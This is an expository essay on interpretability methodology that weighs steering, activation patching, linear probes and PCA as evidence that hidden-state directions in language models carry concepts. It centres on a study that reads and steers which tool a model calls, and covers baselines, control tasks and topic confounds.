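# Steering, Patching, Probes and PCA as Evidence That a Direction in a Language Model Carries a Concept

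## What it means for a direction to carry a concept

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes each prediction in successive steps called layers. At each token, every layer takes in a long list of numbers, adds something to it and passes it on. The list at one token and one layer is called a hidden state, or the residual stream. It is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction is an arrow in that space, and researchers can measure how far a hidden state lies along it or push the state further. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, often claim that a particular direction carries a particular concept, such as the sentiment of a review, the truth of a statement, or the tool that a model is about to call.

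### From a request to a tool call

In the last step from hidden state to text, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. It holds one vector for each token, and these vectors together are its output weights. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the state that the text x produces and γ(y) is the vector for token y. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores, called the logit gap. If the token that begins one tool's name scores two points above the token that begins another's, it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come next.

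Under this rule, anyone with access to the weights can raise the score of token y by pushing the final state along γ(y), whatever the text was about. When y is the first token of a tool's name, γ(y) is the tool's output direction.

A language model calls a tool by writing text. A developer lists the available tools in the prompt, the user asks something, and the model writes a tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software then runs the call. If the user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the model might call a weather tool with the location "Tokyo" or a search tool with the query "weather in Tokyo". In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to read this choice from the hidden state before the model writes the call, and to change it.

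Their method is short. For each tool they run two or three example requests, record the hidden states and average them. The average is the tool vector. Subtracting the weather tool's vector from the search tool's gives the steering direction from weather to search. They then take a new weather request, add a multiple α of that direction to its hidden state,

h′ = h + α (search vector − weather vector),

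and let the model carry on. If it now calls the search tool, the call has switched.

The main tool list has 15 entries, giving 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of source and target tools. The models come from three families with public weights, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The first version of the work, from May 2026, tested 30 of the pairs per model and reported steering accuracy of 77–100%. The December 2026 revision tested all 210 and reported 56–78%, depending on the model, so any number quoted from this work should be accompanied by its version.

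### Four methods and a ranking

Claims about directions rest mostly on four methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most, and shows how many of them account for most of the variation. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, measures how well a state predicts a label. Steering adds a direction to the state and measures how the output changes. Activation patching copies all or part of a state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes.

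Few researchers give steering, patching, probes and PCA equal weight. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues write that the interventional evidence (steering and patching) "is what actually distinguishes tool identity from generic semantic structure", and that PCA dimension counts do not. They had reason to discount the counts, because unrelated questions placed behind the same prompt compressed into a small space just as well as tool requests did. They grouped the interventions with a probe that they trained and tested within a single topic, and treated both as stronger evidence than the counts.

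Whether this plausible ranking is right depends on what one wants the evidence to establish. "Carries a concept" can mean several quite different things, which an artificial example helps to distinguish.

### A toy model

Suppose that a hidden state has only three coordinates: topic, choice and name score. Topic records what the request is about. Choice records which tool suits it. Name score is whatever already counts directly towards writing the word "search". The weather tool's vector is (−3, −1, 0) and the search tool's vector is (3, 1, 0). The model calls search when

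2 × choice + name score > 0,

and otherwise calls the weather tool. Topic does not appear in the rule, so it has no effect on the call, although it is the coordinate on which the two tools differ most.

| Hidden state | Topic | Choice | Name score | 2 × choice + name score | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather tool's vector | −3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | weather |
| Search tool's vector | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | search |
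| Weather, with the topic of search | 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | weather |
| Weather, with the choice of search | −3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | search |
| Weather, with name score raised to 3 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 1 | search |

The steering direction from weather to search is (6, 2, 0). Adding it to the weather state at strength α gives a sum of 4α − 2, so the call switches to search once α exceeds 0.5. Topic accounts for 36 of the 40 units of the direction's squared length, or 90%, but contributes nothing to the switch. Someone could reasonably call this a search-tool direction based only on the switch, or a topic direction based only on the vector.

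### Three questions in one claim

The claim that a direction carries the concept of a tool has three parts. The first is that information about the tool is present in the state, and the second is that the model uses that information. The third, called concept identity, is that the direction represents the tool and not something that usually accompanies it, such as the topic of the request or the tool's name.

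Philosophers of cognitive science have argued for decades about when an inner state of a system represents something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns conditions that many of them share into tests for language models. Harding proposes three criteria for whether a pattern of hidden states represents a property of the input: the pattern bears information about the property (Information), the model uses that information to perform its task (Use), and a state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

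**Presence.** Information is the cheapest of the criteria to satisfy. On Harding's account it holds when a probe succeeds on states that played no part in its training. The argument runs through mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state h reduces one's uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the state h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss is never below H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the information the state contains about Z. For example, if Z is which of two equally common tools is used, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the states contain at least 0.8 bits of information about the tool. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might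 have succeeded.

Harding adds that information belongs to a set of states, not to a single state, because a value that could not have been different carries no information. Whether the information is present therefore depends on which requests one collects. If every request in the toy model were about the weather, topic would be constant and nobody could use it to predict a call.

A model's state can contain information that the model doesn't use. In the toy model, a classifier that reads only topic predicts the call correctly for both tool vectors, even though topic plays no part in producing the call. A classifier that reads only choice does equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, and that their accuracy doesn't show which of those directions, if any,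 the model uses. One way to test whether the model uses a direction is to find it with a probe, remove it from the states and measure how much worse the model then performs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this method to Elazar and colleagues.

Harding's test for use is similar but stricter. Nobody knows how the later layers read a property off the state, so the edit has to reduce the information available to every plausible probe, not just the one being used. The edit also has to cause the right kind of damage. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might put 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are" before the edit. If removing information about grammatical number splits the probability evenly between the two, the model was using that information. If the probabilities change to 99% "was" and 1% "were",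 performance may have dropped, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural. Likewise, an edit that removes tool information should leave the probability split between tools on the model's list. If the edit produces garbled text, it has damaged something, but the output doesn't show what.

**Concept identity.** Even an effect of the right kind leaves doubt about which concept is responsible, because a state carries information about many properties and an edit aimed at one may disturb another. Harding illustrates this with BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks, and the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". Researchers suspect that BERT picks "waves" over "wave" because it represents which nouns are singular. They edit the state to remove that information, and BERT becomes unsure. Unknown to them, the edit has also scrambled information about the sentence's grammatical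 structure, which could have made BERT unsure on its own.

Harding's control condition therefore requires the edit to leave the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. No experiment can check every other property, so in practice researchers list the rivals that might plausibly explain the behaviour, and the strength of the evidence depends on how good that list is. Harding also concedes that when two properties occur together in a model's training data, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them the states represent.

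For tool calls, there are two obvious rival explanations, the topic and the tool's name. The weather tool's vector is an average over questions about weather, so the steering direction might only "shift the topic from weather stuff to search stuff", as Wu and colleagues put it. Or it might only raise the score of the token that begins "search", as the output direction does by construction. The December revision compares the steering direction with the output direction layer by layer, and in some middle layers the steering direction switches more calls. In the toy model, topic and name have their own coordinates, so one can read off which of them matters, but the axes of real hidden states aren't labeled.

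The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions, although *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates several of them. Linear separability requires only that a linear classifier can tell the states of one class from those of another. A concept direction in a stricter sense comes from counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ only in one concept. Linear separability does not guarantee that a consistent direction of this kind exists. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) summarises work by Park and colleagues (2024), who also started from counterfactuals and connected one definition of a linear concept to probing and another to steering.

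Tool vectors do not meet the counterfactual standard, because a question about the weather in Tokyo and a request to look something up differ in subject and wording as well as in the tool they need. Averaging over two or three requests per tool reduces the effect of quirks in individual sentences, but it cannot remove a difference that all the weather requests share.

Harding's remaining criterion, **misrepresentation**, bears directly on which concept a direction carries. The example is again BERT, which wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. It may represent "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this by editing the state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether BERT's classification of the sentence improves.

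Errors are useful because they separate things that normally occur together. Suppose a weather request produces the toy state (−3, 0.5, 0). Topic is right but choice is wrong, and the sum of 1 leads the model to call search by mistake. Setting choice back to −1 corrects the call, while no change to topic can. This counts as misrepresentation only if the concept is the tool that the request needs. If the concept is the tool that the model is about to call, the state predicted the call correctly and contained no error. Writers on tool calling easily confuse these two concepts because a competent model usually calls the tool that the request needs.

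*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off its own list of criteria because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects to Harding's tying representation to a particular task, arguing that this makes claims about what a model represents less general and so less explanatory. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps all three criteria. It applies them to a network that determines whether two relations of sameness match, and suggests that when the network gives the wrong label, its misrepresentation of two inputs as the same may help explain the error.

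I think the complaint about tasks is the more serious one for tool calling, because a direction found with a fixed set of 15 tools may not work with a different set.

 

### Four positions on the evidence

People who agree on all these distinctions still disagree about which method to trust. Those who favor geometric evidence hold that the arrangement of the states is itself evidence. PCA needs no labels and doesn't alter the model, they argue, so if the states for different tools form a compact, orderly pattern, the researcher didn't create it by choosing what to look for.

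Defenders of probes answer that a pattern could reflect anything the requests have in common, and that a label is what connects a direction to a concept. Their strongest evidence is a probe that works when all the requests share one topic, because the probe then cannot use the topic to predict the label.

The case for interventions is that changing a state can show whether it matters to the output. This does not require concepts to be perfectly linear. *From Weights to Activations* relies only on the weaker claim that approximate linear structure is stable and widespread enough for interventions to work reliably.

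Sceptics doubt that any of the three methods identifies the concept named in the label. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, studied directions for correctness, social bias and safety in question answering. Correct answers tend to be the ones a model already considers most probable, so the researchers picked out questions where the correct answer and the most probable answer differ. In steering experiments on a small Gemma model, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable. Probes trained on pairs in which the wrong answer was more probable did worse than a simple baseline at picking correct answers, even though their training labels were accurate. These experiments show that a probe and a steering vector can agree with each other, and with the researcher's label, while both track something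 other than the labelled concept.

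## Geometry as evidence, and what PCA cannot separate

Geometric analysis can reveal structure in a model's representations without labels. In some language models, the days of the week lie on one circle and the months of the year lie on another. A circle suits arithmetic that wraps around, such as working out that three days after Saturday is Tuesday. Researchers found these circles with an automated search, then identified tasks of this kind in which models use them. Their intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the whole circle is the basic unit of computation in these tasks. Counting dimensions is therefore not a reliable way to count concepts, since seven days fit into two dimensions and neither dimension represents a single day.

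Truth is another popular example. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) is about linear structure in models' representations of true and false statements. Wu and colleagues cite it as support for the idea that high-level concepts are directions.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made a more ambitious claim. They worked out mathematically what shape a hierarchy of concepts should have and then looked for that shape in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. On their account "animal" has a vector, "mammal" has another, and the step from the first to the second is perpendicular to the first:

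v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

In the slides for their conference talk, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) use intervention to define a concept's direction. Moving a state along that direction should change the probability of the concept and nothing else. The results on the slides are mostly angles and shapes. For example, narrowing "animal" down to "mammal" leaves the amount of "animal" unchanged, and a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile forms a polytope, a solid with the four vectors at its corners.

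### From tool vectors to k90

Wu and colleagues averaged the requests for each tool and then ran PCA on the resulting tool vectors, so they had used labels before running PCA. For K tools with vectors v₁ to v_K, the calculation has four steps.

1. Centre the vectors by subtracting their overall average from each: cᵢ = vᵢ − (1/K) Σⱼ vⱼ.
2. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix C and decompose it as C = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states. The diagonal of S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and sᵢ² measures how much the tool vectors vary along component i.
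3. Add up the shares of variance: Var(k) = (s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + … + s²_{K−1}).
4. Read off k90, the smallest k at which Var(k) reaches 90%.

The sum in the third step stops at K − 1 because K centred points span at most K − 1 dimensions. For example, two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane. A hidden state in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 entries, but PCA can describe 15 tool vectors exactly with at most 14 components, so 14 is the number to compare k90 with.

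On Gemma 3 4B, the first component accounts for 27.5% of the variance, the first three for 51.3%, the first five for 67.5% and the first ten for 92.5%, and k90 is 10. The figures for Qwen 3 4B are close (21.0%, 48.6%, 64.5% and 90.2%), although a different company trained it.

Ten of the 14 components held 93% of the tool vectors' variance, which looked impressive in comparison with random points. Wu and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 random points from a Gaussian distribution and found that ten components held only 74% of their variance on average. The tool vectors' share was 96 standard deviations above that average. The 74% is about what one should expect, because random points in thousands of dimensions spread out almost evenly. Each of the 14 components therefore holds roughly a fourteenth of the variance, and ten hold about 71%, plus a little more from chance unevenness.

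K points vary along at most K − 1 principal components, so nine components always hold all the variance of ten points. Wu and colleagues did not allow for this in the first version of their paper, which also analysed ten software-development tools. They found that five components held 82% of the variance and nine held all of it, and concluded that these tools occupied an even smaller space than the original 15. The 82% is not comparable with the earlier 67.5% either, because if the points were evenly spread, five components out of nine would hold about 56% of the variance, while five out of 14 would hold about 36%.

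### The matched-prompt control

A result 96 standard deviations from a Gaussian baseline is weak evidence by itself, because Gaussian points vary equally in every direction and nobody expects hidden states to do that. The states behind the tool vectors all come from one network, at the same position in nearly the same text, with only a request of a few words changing between them. Centring removes whatever is identical in all the states, but changing a few words can still move the state only in certain ways. Any set of short questions used in place of these requests would probably look compact next to Gaussian noise.

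Wu and colleagues tested this with a matched-prompt control. They kept the list of 15 tools and the template and replaced the tool requests with questions about 15 unrelated topics, including Roman history, quantum physics and music theory. As before, they averaged two questions per topic and ran PCA on the 15 averages. They later did the same with 200 real tools and 200 topics.

| k90 | 15 tools | 15 topics | 200 tools | 200 topics |
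|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 9 | 36 | 39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 10 | 8 | 80 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 9 | 72 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 7 | 84 | 11 |

With 15 tools and 15 unrelated topics, the topics were more compact on all four models. Their first four principal components held 68–84% of the variance, compared with 56–61% for the tools. Earlier drafts suggested the opposite because they compared the share in four components for topics with the share in all 14 for tools, which is always 100%.

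With 200 of each, there is no consistent pattern. Tools spread over more dimensions than topics on two models and over fewer on Llama, and the difference on Gemma 3 4B is negligible. The 11 for Gemma 3 12B is odd, since a single component accounts for 72% of the variance among its topic averages. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on random subsets containing 80% of the requests, the range of differences excluded zero for every model except Gemma 3 4B, so sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement between models.

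The control may not rule out tool structure, because its prompt ends with the opening of a tool call and the model is about to name a tool whatever the question is. It might well pick the search tool for most topics, including Roman history and quantum physics. The topic averages would then share a tool, and the extra dimensions in the tool vectors could reflect the choice of tool. But this explanation changes the claim from "tools are compact" to "tools are less compact than topics", and the Llama result with 200 tools goes against the new claim. If both a lower and a higher k90 can count in favour of tool structure, k90 doesn't test for it.

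Two other controls ruled out the tools' names and their order in the list as the source of the pattern. Replacing the names with anonymous labels, from tool_00 to tool_14, left k90 at 9–11. Shuffling the list barely changed the tool vectors, and which tool a request called for accounted for four to five times as much variance as the tool's place in the list. The pattern could still come from the subjects of the requests, so the first version relies on a probe trained within a single topic.

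### Cosines

A simpler geometric measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Cosines between hidden states are nearly always high, and the shared prompt explains much of this. Suppose that every state is the sum of a shared part p and an individual part r, that all the individual parts have the same length, and that they are perpendicular to p and to one another. The cosine between any two states is then

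|p|² / (|p|² + |r|²).

If the individual part makes up only 4% of each vector's squared length, every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.96, however different their individual parts are.

On Gemma 3 4B, the average cosine was 0.960 between 200 tool vectors and 0.957 between 200 topic averages under the same prompt. On the other three models in the table, the tool vectors were less alike than the topic averages: 0.927 against 0.963 on Gemma 3 12B, 0.873 against 0.947 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.792 against 0.945 on Qwen 3 4B. A cosine of 0.96 between tool vectors is therefore almost no evidence of anything specific to tools.

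The Llama figures also show that two geometric measures can give opposite results for the same model. Llama's tool vectors are more spread out than its topic averages by cosine, yet they occupy fewer dimensions by k90 (72 against 83). This is possible because cosine reflects how far apart the vectors are relative to their length, while k90 reflects how many directions they spread in and would stay the same if every difference doubled. Llama's tools could therefore be described as "dispersed" based on cosine or "clustered" based on k90.

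Subtracting the average first makes cosines more informative. With the 15-tool list, Wu and colleagues subtracted the mean over 120 requests and found that requests for the same tool still resembled one another. The nearest tool vector was the right one for 94–98% of held-out requests. They describe this as an easy case because they wrote each request to fit one tool. The result is also not purely geometric evidence, since it depends on knowing which tool each request calls for.

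### More tools, longer prompts

ToolBench is a collection of more than 12,000 real programming interfaces (APIs) that a model can call as tools. Wu and colleagues sampled from 49 of its subject areas and recomputed k90 on Gemma 3 4B for increasingly long tool lists.

| Tools | k90 | Maximum | k90 for random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 49 | 43 |
| 100 | 26 | 99 | 86 |
| 200 | 36 | 199 | 167 |
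| 500 | 57 | 499 | 392 |

k90 falls from 35% to 11% of the maximum, which the first version presents as compression that improves with scale. A simpler explanation is that the number of subject areas stays at 49, so later tools increasingly resemble tools already on the list and add few new directions. The random points in the last column have no subject areas.

The curve also depends on choices that have little to do with how a model represents tools, such as the length of the prompt. When the list included a description of each tool, k90 on Gemma 3 4B dropped from 57 at 500 tools to 27 at 750 and 22 at 1,000, by which point the prompt exceeded 16,000 tokens. Without descriptions, the prompt stayed under 12,000 tokens even with 2,000 tools, and k90 rose to 122. The drop seems to reflect the model's difficulty with long prompts rather than a more compact representation of the tools.

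Sampling matters about as much. Choosing 500 tools with more varied names from the same subject areas gave a k90 of 30 instead of 57. The k90 was 32 for 500 finance tools and 5 for 500 entertainment tools. For sports tools, it fell from 33 with 200 tools to 11 with 500.

In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues proposed that the size of the tool space can be predicted from a model's number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They dropped the idea in the revision because models with more heads also differ in width, size, architecture and training data. They also corrected the head count of the largest Gemma model from 16 to 32. With 500 tools, that model has a k90 of 131, close to the 129 of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which has half as many heads.

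### What variance leaves out

A model may not use the direction along which its states vary most, a more basic problem that would remain even with a perfect baseline. In the toy model, topic supplies 36 of the 40 units of squared distance between the weather and search vectors but has no effect on the call. PCA on these two vectors returns a single component, which accounts for 100% of the variance and lies within 19 degrees of the topic axis. Keeping only the coordinate with the most variance would discard the one that decides the call.

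In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied concept vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break hidden states down into separate features. They looked for parallelograms such as the one in which "man" is to "woman" as "king" is to "queen". The parallelograms became much cleaner once the researchers removed "distractor directions", such as word length, which had obscured them. But deciding that word length is a distraction requires a view about which concepts matter, and unsupervised geometry was attractive mainly because it did not require one.

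PCA also requires its components to be perpendicular, but the directions that carry concepts may not be. Suppose two concepts vary independently and with equal variance along unit vectors u and w, which have a cosine of 0.6. PCA returns the directions u + w and u − w, which account for 80% and 20% of the variance. Neither direction matches either concept, and someone who saw only the percentages might think the data contained one important concept and one minor one.

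k90 also does not count concepts, because networks can hold more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in both versions of their paper, but in the first they still treat k90 as a rough measure of how many independent directions the model uses for tools. In the revision, they call it a measure of spread and use PCA only as a description.

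In base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, ten components account for 89–93% of the variance in the tool vectors. That is about the same as in the instruction-tuned models, but in the first version steering worked much less well on the base models. So k90 doesn't measure whatever instruction training changes about tool calling.

### Right angles everywhere

The geometry of concept hierarchies ran into trouble with its baseline too. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the right angles and polytopes that Park and colleagues report would appear with almost any data. The reason lies in a preparatory step called whitening. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues replace each token's output vector γ(y) with

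g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ).

This stretches and shrinks the space until the output vectors vary equally in all directions. Golechha and colleagues first consider a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, where on their argument whitening makes all the token vectors perpendicular to one another. Every hierarchy one cares to invent then has the predicted shape. Take six tokens, a to f, and declare that a, b and c form a category. With the average of its members as its vector, the category is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the member a is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from the category to a is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the category's vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. That is the relation between "animal" and "mammal", for a category that means nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the members instead of the average. With the sum this particular relation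 fails, since the product comes to −2, but their point survives the correction.)

Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the right angles are no longer exact, but they are still close. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Polytopes arise even more easily, because any few vectors in general position are the corners of one, and in a space that large another vector will almost never fall inside it.

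Golechha and colleagues also reran the original code on other data. They made five categories of roughly a hundred unrelated objects each and found the same right angles and solids. They found them again for animals after replacing the model's output weights with random, untrained ones. When they ran the code on emotions, "joy" was perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

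This shows that right angles after whitening are no evidence for hierarchies of concepts, though models may still have them. The slides by Choe and colleagues contain a more demanding test, which compares the cosines between concept vectors with the distances between the same concepts in WordNet, and compares both with the cosines of shuffled vectors. Random vectors would not reproduce WordNet's pattern just by being perpendicular to everything. Some of the match may still come from shared words, because words for mammals are also words for animals. In the six-token example, the category and its member a have a cosine of 0.58 only because a belongs to both. A convincing baseline would keep such overlaps and randomise everything else.

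### Finding something to test

Geometry is more useful earlier, when a researcher is deciding what to test and where. On Qwen 3 4B, the distance between the weather and search vectors is 0.3 at the first layer, 12 at layer 18, 38 at layer 23 and 253 at the last layer. Steering failed at the layers tested up to 18 and succeeded from layer 23 on. The distances alone could not have shown that steering would work, but they indicate which layers are not worth trying.

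Measurements in the full space can also check the impression left by a PCA plot. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues plotted 39 tools from three sources along the first three principal components and concluded that all the tools shared one small space. The plot showed only 59% of the variance, so the sources could still have differed in the rest. For the revision, they tried to guess each tool's source from its nearest neighbour in the full space. They were right 44% of the time, against 38% for always guessing the largest source. This test could have shown that the sources were separate, but it showed that they overlap.

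*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) separates these kinds of evidence. Park and colleagues' method cannot handle relations in which a name takes more than one token, such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. The paper asks whether a method can recover and steer these relations, and treats the geometry that method reveals as a separate question. It calls a test a stronger causal test only if it checks whether an edit fits the wider hierarchy. For example, an edit that stops a model from treating Babe Ruth as a baseball player should have some effect on whether the model treats him as an athlete.

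## Probes as evidence, and why the topic must be held fixed

A probe tests for a concept chosen in advance, whereas PCA returns directions that someone has to interpret afterwards. For example, a researcher who suspects that hidden states record which tool a model is about to call can label each state with its tool, train a classifier on some of the states, and measure how often it predicts the right tool for the others. If the suspicion is wrong, the classifier should do no better than chance. Probing also doesn't edit the model's hidden states, so there is no risk of studying states that the model would never reach on its own.

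Neither advantage shows which property of the state the classifier relies on, and a classifier that has only learned to recognise weather questions may still reach perfect accuracy.

### Training a linear probe

For K tools, a linear probe has one vector a_k and one number b_k per tool. It turns a state h into probabilities:

p(tool k | h) = exp(a_k · h + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(a_j · h + b_j).

Logistic regression adjusts the vectors and numbers to make the correct labels of the training states as probable as possible. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights and keep a fifth of the states for testing. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this method to train probes that read, for example, which arithmetic operation a reasoning step uses. Wu and colleagues use nearly the same method for tools.

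The probe distinguishes two tools along the direction a_search − a_weather, which may differ from the steering direction. This direction depends on both the average state for each tool and how much states for the same tool vary, because training gives more weight to coordinates that predict the label reliably. A good probe therefore shows that some direction separates the tools, but the difference between the averages may separate them less well.

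A probe's accuracy on its training states is almost no evidence, so the evidence has to come from held-out states. Gemma 3 4B's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 200 points unless the points are arranged in an unusual way.

### Control tasks

Even on held-out data, a probe's accuracy can depend more on what the probe learned in training than on what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. These tags don't reflect anything ELMo could have learned from text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each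 word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on invented ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high score on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo because it does nearly as well on meaningless ones. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

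Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe predict both real and invented tags.

That explanation is a problem for the method because it means that control accuracy depends on the states as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper concludes that a representation can contain the information needed to predict labels even when those labels are random.

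Many researchers use a looser control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the real labels to create its control task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as random labels for the inputs and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. Shuffling labels example by example may catch a mistake in the code, but it does not measure memorisation. In the original control, "dog" keeps the same invented tag throughout, so a probe that has memorised the tags scores well on new sentences containing the word. If every example gets its own random label, any probe scores about chance on held-out data, however much it has memorised, because the memorised labels don't help predict the new ones.

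### Holding the topic fixed

None of these controls deals with a real property that happens to predict the label, as topic does in the toy model. Training pushes a probe toward relying on such a property. With a penalty on large weights, the probe's direction is proportional to the search tool's vector, (3, 1, 0), so topic gets three times the weight of choice. When the model has chosen search on a weather request, (−3, 1, 0), this probe computes −9 + 1 = −8 and wrongly predicts weather. Rescaling the coordinates to equal spread before training, as Wu and colleagues do with real states, would give topic and choice equal weight, and the probe's score on this request would be 0, favoring neither tool.

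When topic is zero for every request, the two tools give (0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These differ only in choice, so a successful probe has to use choice.

Another way to check whether a probe depends on topic is to test it on topics that were not in its training data. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, did this with arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy, and eight older language models such as BERT and GPT-2. They trained each probe twice, once with the same topics in training and testing and once with different ones, and scored it with F1, which both misses and false alarms lower.

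The drop in scores on unfamiliar subjects depended heavily on the label. It averaged 0.5 points for parts of speech, 1.2 for grammatical dependencies, 4.5 for named entities such as organisations, and 11.0 for stance, meaning whether an argument is for, against or neutral. Part of the reason is vocabulary, since 49% of the named entities in the test were new to the probe when the subjects did not overlap, compared with 35% when they did. The ranking of models also changed, with BART giving the best stance probe on familiar subjects but only the third best on unfamiliar ones.

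Waldis and colleagues call the first condition "In-Topic", but it mixes all the topics rather than holding one fixed, so a high In-Topic score is not evidence against a topic shortcut. Their cross-topic test is hard to apply to tools. People can be for or against something on any topic, but a weather tool receives only weather requests, so there is no second topic to test it on. The remaining option is to keep the topic the same and check whether a probe can still distinguish the tools.

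Other nuisance variables, such as position, need to be controlled for the same reason. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching with a state from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the states and success. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

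### The airline probe

Wu and colleagues held the topic fixed by using the airline environment of τ-bench, a benchmark of multi-turn customer-service tasks. The environment has 14 tools, including ones for booking reservations, cancelling them and searching for direct flights. The researchers had five models work through the tasks, recorded the hidden state just before each tool name, and trained a linear probe to predict the name from that state. For each model, they kept only the tools it had called at least ten times, which left five to nine labels.

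| Model | Labels | Test calls | Share of most frequent tool | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 51 | 24% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 59 | 22% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5 | 24 | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6 | 40 | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 5 | 28 | 32% | 89% |

If the states showed only that the conversation was about an airline, the best a probe could do would be to name the most frequent tool every time. The real probes beat that baseline by 33 to 57 percentage points. Replacing the states with Gaussian noise gave 18–42% accuracy, which is roughly the range of the most frequent tools' shares, as expected. On Qwen 3 4B's test set, 42% would be 10 of the 24 calls, and the most frequent tool accounts for 9.

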